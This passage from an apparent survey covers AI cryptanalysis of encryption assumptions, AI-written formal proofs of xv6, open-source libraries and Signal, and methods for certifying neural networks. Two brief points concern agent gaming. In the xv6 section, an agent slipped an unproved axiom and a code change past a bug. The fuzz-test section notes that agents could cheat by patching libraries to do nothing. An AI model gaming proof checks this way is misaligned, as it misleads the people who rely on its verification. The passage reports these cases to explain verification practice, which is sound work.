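| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | Half the work at 2^1,250 numbers |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | Half the work at 2^2,000 points |
| 3-SAT | 2^(cn) for some fixed c above 0 | 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) | No gain below 2^131,071 values and conditions |

The sizes in the first two rows are the solutions to n^0.0008 = 2 and n^0.0005 = 2, and ignore any extra overhead in the new algorithms. For a billion numbers, the 3SUM saving would be under 2%. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm just tries every combination on any input smaller than the last figure, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

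Deployed encryption needs a problem that takes an attacker astronomically more computation than the user, so it cannot depend on 3SUM or shortest paths. With 3SUM, if the user handled a billion numbers, an attacker would need only about 10^18 steps, which a large data centre could finish in minutes.

These results are still a warning about how researchers judge hardness. Researchers had linked many problems by reductions and took the failure to solve any of them as evidence that all were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that "the evidence seemed good" for the hardness of one central problem. The same reductions then turned one new algorithm into faster algorithms for many problems. Cryptographic schemes that share an assumption carry a similar risk, because they all fail if it is false.

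### Structured lattices

In November, an assumption that deployed encryption relies on came into question. ML-KEM, NIST's main post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, relies on certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, being hard to solve. Its lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes keys smaller and computation faster. In 2025, post-quantum encryption protected over 35% of Cloudflare's non-automated web traffic.

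On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. For some of these problems its running time is n^(O(log n)), which grows much more slowly than an exponential. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who saw the results in advance, estimates that using it to attack even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations, but still too many to be practical. The new algorithm's advantage appears as n grows, but ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and increases security by using more components.

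CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether they will get close to breaking the real standard. Critics had long been wary of the structure. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), a polynomial-time quantum attack breaks a famous 2009 scheme for computing on encrypted data with the same standard choice of structure. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without this structure, and some of its results strengthened the case for them, though schemes based on them are less efficient.

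### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly reported a separate set of findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently found flaws in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so no software patch can remove them. The companies said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public.

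The two companies did not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. Both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. RSA or elliptic curves seem most likely to be affected, because the recommended remedy is to stop using the older public-key methods, but the companies have not confirmed this.

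The NSA had already told operators of national security systems on 2 December to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption, and US agencies said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

Shafi Goldwasser, whose work with Micali had started this field, responded on 4 December, the day before the joint statement, with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She denied that the mathematical foundations were crumbling. She argued that confidence in a scheme should come from its surviving serious attacks, so AI systems that attack schemes are useful. She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded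 a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is standard among cryptographers.

Because of the secrecy, cryptographers outside the two companies cannot check the findings or tell which related schemes to distrust. CIRG has asked AI companies to report which systems their models failed to break and how hard the companies tried. Without such reports, only the companies learn from failed attacks.

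### How far replaceable algorithms limit the damage

When an assumption fails, the reduction still shows which guarantees no longer hold. That makes it easier to decide what to replace, if people know where they use each algorithm. But the guarantee was only as good as the evidence for the assumption, and much of that evidence was that experts had failed for decades to solve the problem. Their failure is weaker evidence if an AI system can find in weeks what they missed.

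One precaution is to rely on two unrelated assumptions at once. Many browsers now agree on one secret with Curve25519 and another with ML-KEM, then hash the two together to make the key, so an attacker has to break both. Using both adds about 2.3 kilobytes to a connection. This precaution has already worked once. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real Chrome traffic but always paired it with Curve25519, so the 2022 attack on SIKE was not enough to expose those conversations.

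Replacing a broken scheme works better for signatures than for encryption. Once everyone stops accepting a broken signature scheme, new forgeries are useless, but encrypted messages that somebody has already recorded stay readable after the switch. The cryptographer Michele Mosca points out that if data must stay secret for x years and the switch takes y years, a break within x + y years will expose some of it. If a hospital needs five years to switch and its medical records must stay private for 30 years, the assumption behind its current encryption has to hold for 35 years.

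Switching to a new algorithm is slow. Researchers published a theoretical attack on the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, but the major browsers did not stop trusting certificates that used it until 2017. The US government has moved its post-quantum deadline from 2035 to 2030, but some equipment cannot be updated at all. Switching too quickly is also risky. Ryan (2026) advised users of ML-KEM to do nothing for now in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys is a greater risk than the new attack. Supporting several algorithms can help attackers too. In 2015, two attacks on TLS tricked servers into using weak methods from the 1990s that their owners had never turned off.

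If lattice-based encryption were broken, the obvious replacement would be a scheme that Robert McEliece published in 1978. *Beyond LWE* reports that attacks on this scheme have improved since 2024. Some estimates suggest that breaking it could take as few as 2^89 operations, though they rest on assumptions tested only on small keys. Germany's information security agency has advised against new deployments of the scheme.

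In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green thought it "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world was already changing its cryptographic algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems or if secure public-key encryption turns out to be impossible. Without public-key encryption, ciphers like AES could still work, but two people would have to share a secret key before they could talk privately.

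## AI-written proofs and the cost of verification, 2025 and 2026

The AI systems that found weaknesses in cryptographic schemes in 2026 can also write proofs about software. Such proofs had stayed rare partly because specialists had to write them by hand, which took about 20 person-years for seL4. In 2026, AI agents wrote proofs about a Unix-like kernel, 123 open-source libraries and part of the messaging app Signal.

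### Why an untrusted author can write a proof

Language models often produce work that looks right but is wrong, so someone has to check it. With a proof, a small program can do the checking. This is a statement about the repaired midpoint line in Lean, followed by its proof:

```
theorem mid_ok (low high M : Nat)
    (h1 : low ≤ high) (h2 : high ≤ M) :
    low + (high - low) / 2 ≤ M := by
  omega
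```

The first three lines state the theorem that, for all whole numbers with low ≤ high ≤ M, the midpoint is at most M. The last line is the proof, a command that calls a solver for simple arithmetic. If an AI system writes a proof that does not work, Lean rejects it and prints an error, which the system can use to try again. If the third line had `low + high` instead of the midpoint, every attempt would fail because the statement would be false. Anyone who trusts Lean's kernel can skip the proof, however long it is, and read only the statement.

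In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, forecast on these grounds that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He thought it did not matter if a model wrote a nonsensical proof, since the checker would reject it and the model would have to retry. He also expected demand for verification to grow as AI writes more code, because people will need some way to trust that code, and he would rather have a proof than ask a person to review it.

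The same reasoning answers De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's worry about long proofs that nobody reads. An AI-written proof can be even longer relative to the code than the one they imagined, but people still need to trust only the small checker.

The first tests of AI-written proofs on real software were promising but limited. In February 2026 AutoReal, a system that uses a language model to write Isabelle proofs, proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%) from the seL4 project. In March another system, Stepwise, proved 77.6% of a different set of seL4 theorems. Both tests were easier than verifying a new kernel because people had already written the theorems and the definitions and invariants they depend on. Writing these had been much of the seL4 team's work.

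Lean's developers report that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The 39,000-line development took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, which is a speedup of about four to five times. Claude handled routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. Engineers writing on category.xyz expect larger gains. In July 2025 they spent four person-weeks proving by hand that every transaction their blockchain accepts can pay its fees. They would not be surprised if agents could now do over 95% of that proof, but they have not measured this.

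### The xv6 kernel

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, fewer than seL4, but it does more of what ordinary kernels do. It contains a file system and a disk driver, and it runs on several processor cores at once. Its programmers did not design it for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report verifying it in 102 days with Claude agents, including the time they spent building their framework.

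Their theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it does not depend on the compiler. It also covers a few ordinary programs, such as the shell. If the user types `echo hello world` at the console, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. This holds however the eight cores interleave their work, even after a power failure and restart.

Concurrency was a major obstacle, as it had been for the multicore version of seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used *concurrent separation logic*, in which a proof about a piece of code may rely only on data that the code owns. Code owns shared data only while it holds the lock that protects that data. The agents could therefore verify one function at a time without considering what other cores might be doing.

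One of the bugs they found was in the xv6 function that cleans up after a finished process. Each process has a record of which process started it, and a lock protects these records. The function changed the record without taking that lock. The agents could not complete the function's proof because, without the lock, the code did not own the data it was changing.

The project found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. Another bug resembled Bloch's overflow. xv6 counts each file's names but did not check whether the count had become too large to store. A user who created enough names could make the count wrap around to a negative number, and deleting one of the names would then crash the kernel.

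Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. They typically told an agent to specify and prove one system call. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq, and other tools generated 331,000 more.

The agents were good at proving things but bad at choosing abstractions. They first described the file system in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, which made the specifications too long and fragile to use, so the authors had to make the agents define files and directories. Several times, an agent added lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal, and the authors threw the work away and started again with more precise instructions. One agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved axiom to get past a bug it had not noticed. Rocq can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so people can catch added axioms without reading the proof.

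A proof about compiled code has to change whenever the code does, since even a small edit moves many of the addresses in the program. The xv6 proofs were updated 26 times for new versions of the code. Of the 25 updates that could be measured, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. The seL4 team had needed two to three days to redo its proofs for a small optimisation. Since the A1 systems, one of the strongest objections to verified software had been that products change faster than people can redo the proofs. That objection looks much weaker if agents can redo the proofs overnight.

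The xv6 theorem still leaves a lot out. It limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a machine that hung forever would satisfy it. It does not rule out one process learning another's secrets, whereas seL4's proofs rule out such leaks except through timing. xv6 runs on RISC-V processors, and the theorem assumes that they reorder memory operations less freely than the RISC-V standard allows.

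### Fuzz tests as specifications

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that covered far more software but proved less about it. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company, and Zeldovich also co-wrote the paper.

Many open-source libraries already come with small test programs for fuzzing. As *Pre-QED* explains, the project turned each test program into a theorem:

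1. A compiler combines the library and its test program into one RISC-V program, with extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
2. A tool adds formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof of the statement in Rocq.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the tool generates a new statement for the patched version.

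The last step lets agents cheat, because a library that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalised patches, rewarded agents for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for auditing.

The agents completed proofs for 239 test programs from 123 libraries. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total at 180 million lines. The agents found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try.

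The project could cover so many libraries because nobody had to write a specification for each one. "Never crashes" means the same thing in every program, as does memory safety. But the theorem covers only the way the test program uses the library.

*Pre-QED* illustrates the problem with a small example library for opening, reading and closing data streams. The test program reads once, and a proof that it never crashes succeeds. But the library limits each read to the length of the whole stream instead of the part that remains. If a program makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte stream, the second goes 16 bytes past the end. Reading a stream in pieces is normal, so many users of such a library would run into the bug.

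Most people also run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, not RISC-V. The RISC-V proofs are still good evidence, because a mistake in the source code usually affects every version, but they do not cover errors that a compiler makes when compiling for another processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering the complete run of an ordinary x86 Linux program. Leip notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

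Agents can prove more than the absence of crashes when a good specification already exists. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for zlib, a common compression format.

### Signal's compiled code

In November 2026 Google DeepMind applied the same approach to security. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that agents from the AlphaProof Code system had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. DeepMind's announcement gives the length of the Lean proof as over three million lines, while EconoTimes cites the technical paper for a figure of about 6.5 million.

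Cryptographers had usually proved properties of protocols, while verification specialists had proved properties of code. The attack on WPA2 exploited a gap between these two kinds of proof. A security proof about the compiled program leaves much less room for such attacks.

The proofs cover four properties of Signal's messages: outsiders cannot read them, outsiders cannot forge them, an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and the conversation eventually becomes secure again after a theft. Like the reductions behind TLS 1.3, the proofs assume that the underlying cryptographic components are secure. They cover only attackers with ordinary computers. For an attacker with a future quantum computer, DeepMind proved only that the initial exchange of keys stays secret. That proof uses a simpler *symbolic* model, which assumes encryption is unbreakable and is used to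 find flaws in the way messages are combined and exchanged.

DeepMind's agents worked on a small command-line program, not the whole app. The program uses Signal's library to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The proof also leaves out key generation. If a phone chose predictable keys, an attacker could guess them, and the other guarantees would offer little protection.

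### What a proof costs now

| Project | Code covered | Lines of proof | Main result | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C, less start-up code | 200,000 | The C code does only what a full specification allows | Compiler, hardware, several cores |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, plus a few user programs | 1.6 million | The kernel keeps its invariants, and the shell prints only what it should | Secrecy, any guarantee of progress |
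| Fuzz tests, 2026 | 239 compiled programs | 180 million | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | Other ways of using the libraries |
| Signal, 2026 | One compiled program | 6.5 million | Secrecy and authenticity of messages | Key generation, most of the app |

If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on xv6 every day for 102 days, they spent 204 person-days, or about 0.56 person-years. The seL4 proof took 20.5 person-years, about 37 times as much. Because xv6 is smaller, the seL4 proof took only about 28 times as much effort per line of code.

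The xv6 proof is much longer relative to its code than the seL4 proof. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts seL4 at 23 lines of proof per line of C. The figure for xv6 is about 240, or 190 without tool-generated lines. Part of the difference comes from working with machine code and several cores, and part from wordy proofs. Agents often spelled out each step where a person would have called a general search command, because explicit steps made the proofs faster to check. An agent later translated the whole proof from Rocq to Lean, and the Lean version was about half as long.

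The projects also proved different things. seL4's specification describes everything the kernel may do, and xv6's theorem has no equivalent of seL4's later secrecy proofs. But the xv6 proof covers the file system, several cores and the details of the hardware, which the original seL4 proof left out or assumed to be correct. The xv6 project also had an advantage that few others would have, because Kaashoek helped write xv6, and he and his coauthor had both been verifying systems software for over a decade. The seL4 team had to invent many of its methods.

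Computing costs are also hard to compare. The authors paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the rent of several cloud machines. But the agents read 174.3 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and a flat subscription may not reflect what that costs to provide. Of these tokens, 171.8 billion came from a cache, which is much cheaper than processing them afresh. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million, the cached tokens alone would cost about $86,000. The authors' time would add about $78,000 at the $139,000 per person-year implied by the seL4 team's figures. The total is about $25 per line, compared with about $330 for seL4's proof. Even on this much less favourable count, the cost per line fell by more than a factor of ten.

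It is less clear how far the saving extends to bigger programs. An estimate from early 2026 was that verifying a 100,000-line program would take 200 person-years, even if AI made the work ten times faster. The same number follows from seL4's figures and the rule that proofs grow with the square of the specification. A program about ten times as large as seL4 would take 2,000 person-years to verify, and a tenfold speed-up would reduce that to 200.

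Even with the more than tenfold speed-up for xv6, verifying a program of 100,000 lines would take about 126 person-years under the square rule, because the program is 15 times as large as xv6 and would need about 225 times as much work. If the human work grew only in proportion to the code, it would take about eight person-years. The three large projects don't show which estimate is closer, because none of them proved the full correctness of a program that size.

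Human effort may grow more slowly than the square rule suggests. The rule describes proof length, and the seL4 group found that effort rose in step with length because people wrote the proofs. They wrote fewer than 10,000 lines of seL4's proof per person-year. For xv6, agents produced more than two million lines for each person-year of the researchers' time, so length no longer determines how much people have to do. The researchers still had to spend time designing invariants and abstractions, which gets harder as more parts of a program depend on one another. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by choosing separate programs, so the 239th proof was probably no harder than the first.

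### Wrong models and empty theorems

With agents writing the proofs, people spend more of their effort on the statements. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that nobody needs to review a proof that a checker has accepted, but somebody does need to review the definitions it uses. A checker cannot tell whether those definitions mean what people think they mean. A second small theorem in Lean shows how badly this can go:

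```
theorem sum_ok (low high M : Nat)
    (h1 : low ≤ high) (h2 : high < low) :
    low + high ≤ M := by
  omega
```

Lean accepts this proof, although the third line seems to rule out the overflow in Bentley's program. The second line requires low to be both at most high and greater than high. No numbers satisfy both conditions, so the theorem is true but covers no cases. Logicians call such a statement *vacuous*. The contradiction is easy to spot here, but much harder when the conditions are spread over thousands of lines.

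Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich believed they had proved that the file system survives power failures. When they asked an agent to file away the finished parts of the work, it replied that this part was not finished. The theorem assumed that the machine restarted each time with a new disk, instead of the disk as the power failure had left it. An agent had noted this in a design document, but in a long list of minor details that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. They then had to prove the theorem without that assumption.

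A proof can also rely on a formal model that doesn't match the real machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small test programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and compared the results with their model. They found 35 discrepancies. Most were harmless, but the model's disk always carried out requests in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes did not, so they had to correct the model and redo the disk driver's proof. Even the official formal description of RISC-V had a bug. When one core removed a page of memory from use, another could accidentally bring it back. They noticed the bug because they could not prove that xv6 handled memory correctly on such a machine.

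To trust the theorem about xv6's console, people must review 4,627 lines of xv6 definitions and 21,212 lines describing the processor. The total, about 26,000 lines, is roughly four times the length of the kernel. But most of those lines describe hardware, so people can review them once and reuse them for other programs. Only 1,591 lines of the xv6 definitions describe how the system should behave. DeepMind's proof about Signal also depends on about 26,000 trusted lines.

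Customers may also misunderstand which parts of a product the proof covers. In the compression library lean-zip, for instance, nobody had verified the code that reads archive files. A post on kirancodes.me describes a 156-byte file that was marked as containing several billion gigabytes of data. The archive reader tried to reserve that much memory without checking the file's actual size, and the program crashed. The standard unzip program makes this check.

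Succinct Labs' SP1 Hypercube is a *zkVM*, a system that runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. In October 2025 Succinct announced a project to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips", the components that handle individual RISC-V instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, writes that the work established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system. The announcement named the parts it covered, but a customer who reads that a company has "formally verified" its product could easily assume that the whole product was verified.

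AI can find real bugs without proving that a program is correct. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cherny used a couple of short prompts to have a model describe a software kit in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs. But the model wrote both the formal description and the proofs, so the result shows only that the code matches the model's own description of what it should do. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, though the problems with xv6 support their point.

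Some mistakes in a specification can be caught by testing it. DeepMind put two old bugs back into Signal's code, and the agents proved that each version violated a security theorem. If the agents had still been able to prove the theorem, its statement would have been too weak to rule out those bugs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their kernel specifications by using them to prove what the shell prints. The proof failed wherever a specification was too weak. They also ran xv6 to confirm that it does print something.

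*Pre-QED* proposes replacing fuzz tests with programs that make every permitted sequence of calls to a library, with any valid arguments. In the stream example, such a program would read twice, and the attempt to prove it safe would expose the bug. The paper used AI agents to work out the rules for 29 libraries from their code and documentation, and the results were then checked by hand. It releases these programs as challenges for AI provers. The proofs will be harder because they must cover call sequences of any length and everything the library remembers between calls.

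## Attempts to give guarantees about AI systems, 2016 to 2026

A *neural network* multiplies its input by stored numbers, called parameters, adds the results, and repeats this over many layers. Training adjusts the parameters until the network does well on examples, whereas programmers, or AI agents working for them, write every instruction in an ordinary program for a reason. The code that runs the network's calculation can be short, and a proof assistant could confirm that it multiplies and adds correctly, but the network could still mistake a pedestrian for a shadow.

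Some researchers have tried to prove properties of the network itself, while others leave the network unexplained and prove properties of the surrounding software that controls what the network's output can do.

### What to prove about a network

In 2016 Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry of the University of California, Berkeley, explained why it is hard to specify what a neural network should do. A self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, but nobody has a formula for telling which grids of pixels show one. They suggested specifying how the whole car should behave instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object. Engineers can then work out how often, and how early, the network has to be right for the car to brake in time. But a proof about the whole car also needs a model of the road, the brakes and the people who might step in front of it.

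In 2013 researchers found that they could make an image classifier give a wrong label by changing the image so slightly that people could not see the difference. A network resists this attack on a given image if it gives the same label to every image within some distance of the original. A proof of this is called *certified robustness*. It only requires comparing the network's answers with each other, so nobody has to define a pedestrian or say what the right answer is.

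Before such proofs became practical, researchers developed defences against these attacks by "penetrate and patch", fixing flaws after someone found them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of the defences relied on making attacks harder to compute, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the other partially.

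### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a certificate for almost any classifier without looking inside it. Their method adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The new, smoothed classifier g is:

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + ε) = c is most likely, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

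Here x is the image, and ε adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within this distance of x:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler formula that never overstates the radius is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies are classified as "cat", the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At 99%, the radius is 1.16.

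The formula works because a small shift changes the cloud of noisy copies only a little. Suppose an attacker moves the image a distance d. Among classifiers that answer "cat" on a share p_A of the original cloud, the worst case is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share of "cat" answers falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Every other such classifier keeps at least that share, so the certificate also covers untried attacks within that distance.

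Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. They tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the table, an image counts as certified if the smoothed classifier labels it correctly and its certified radius is at least the one shown.

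| Noise σ | Correct on unaltered images | Certified at radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

An ordinary network of the same design labelled about 76% of the images correctly, so accuracy was 9 percentage points lower with the weakest protection and 32 points lower with the strongest. More noise gives larger radii but hides more of the image. The zeros come from the sampling, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, that establishes only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8 times σ.

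These radii are also very small. Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by about half its range. An ImageNet picture usually has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 such values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each by only 0.5 / √150,528 of its range, or about a third of one brightness level out of 255. A sticker on a road sign changes the image far more than this, so the guarantee does not cover it.

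The loss in accuracy has since shrunk. In 2022 Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used an image-generating model to remove the added noise before passing each picture to a strong classifier. They certified 71% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5 without training either model for this purpose.

A certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer is stable. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks on smoothed classifiers and measures an attack's strength by the certified radius around the altered image. The certificate is valid even though the classifier gives the same wrong answer everywhere within that radius.

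### Bounding every output

Other tools look inside the network and calculate the range of outputs it can produce. Most networks contain units that replace negative numbers with zero. Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that the output y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method tracks each unit's range separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so this method gives an upper bound of 2 for y. That bound is too loose because the method does not account for the fact that the two units cannot both be large at once.

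A better method, *linear bound propagation*, bounds each unit's output from above with a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these bounds, x cancels, so y is at most 1.

When the lines are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1, and the case where x is at most 0 works the same way. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 50 of them could need 2^50, about 10^15. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this kind of problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist. They still verified properties of the networks in ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each of those networks has 300 units.

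ACAS Xu was a good subject because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. An engineer can specify that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network must not rate "no conflict" as a poor option. There is no similar rule for an image, where the inputs are brightness values.

### The 2026 verification competition

Developers of these tools have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's contest, in which 11 teams entered 13 tools. In each test, a tool has a limited time to prove that a network has a given property or find an input that violates it. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that guessed would need to be right almost 94% of the time to break even.

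α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, came first. It combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck from Stony Brook University was second, and PyRAT from the French research agency CEA was third. ACAS Xu was still among the tests, along with image classifiers and a small vision transformer, an image network with the same basic design as a language model.

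The organisers faced a problem much like the one in Bentley's binary search. Many tools treat real numbers as exact, but computers round them. Earlier contests accepted a counterexample if it came close enough to breaking the property, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the stated conditions exactly. If the network's output fell short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result no longer counted against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still change with the details of how a computer runs the network.

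They write that neural network verification "remains an open problem", and the contest's scale supports this. The largest graphics card available to contestants had 24 gigabytes of memory, while a language model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes before any proof begins. The properties that can be specified are also limited. Until this year the contest's specification language could not express a comparison between two networks, and no language can express "gives honest advice" until somebody defines it.

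### Proofs based on how a network works

A tool that uses no information about how a network works has to consider a huge number of cases. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out from a network's parameters what algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested whether such an understanding shortens proofs.

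"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024) describes an attempt to prove a lower bound on the share of inputs a model gets right. The models were 151 transformers, trained from different random starting points to find the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer and fewer than 10,000 parameters.

The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ (16.8 million) inputs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

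A shorter proof uses the algorithm the model has learned. Each model gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies the number it attended to most into its answer. The proof checks these two steps separately:

1. For each possible largest number, find the smallest share of attention it can receive, given how close the other numbers are to it.
2. Check that this share is enough for the copying step to score the largest number above every wrong answer.
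3. Count the inputs for which both steps are certain to work. The model is right on at least that many.

One calculation now covers a whole group of inputs. But the proof has to assume the worst combination in each group, so it cannot count some inputs the model gets right. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 variants of the proof and measured how much computation each needed and how high a bound it gave. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same length, those whose explanation matched the model more closely gave better bounds.

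The main obstacle was that a model's parameters contain noise with no apparent structure alongside the useful pattern. The noise usually cancels out when the model runs, but a short proof cannot assume this. Suppose 1,000 noise terms each lie between −0.01 and 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.3 or less, but in the worst case they add up to 10. The proof must either check the terms one by one, which makes it long, or allow for a total of 10, which may make the bound useless. These allowances multiply when the model has more layers.

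Later work extended the method to slightly harder tasks without removing this obstacle. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that learn the multiplication tables of mathematical groups. Their proof took about 30% of the time needed to try every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful bound, so attempting a proof can expose an explanation that sounds right but leaves too much out. But a threefold speed-up helps very little with verifying large models, where trying every input takes 10^5000 steps.

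The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, has proposed giving up proof at this point and using estimates that treat leftover noise as random until someone finds a pattern in it. Such an estimate might be accurate for large networks, but an attacker could look for inputs where the noise does not cancel.

### Provably safe infrastructure

Other researchers wanted guarantees that did not depend on understanding the network. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people should surround powerful AI with hardware and software that require proofs. A chip would run a program only if the program came with a proof that it met certain rules. Any AI system could write the proof, because a small checker would verify it.

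They applied this to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, in which terrorists use an advanced AI system to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and spread it with drones. The proposal would put a barrier at each stage. The AI system would not release an unsafe design, the DNA synthesis machine would not start without a proof of safety, and the drones would not fly.

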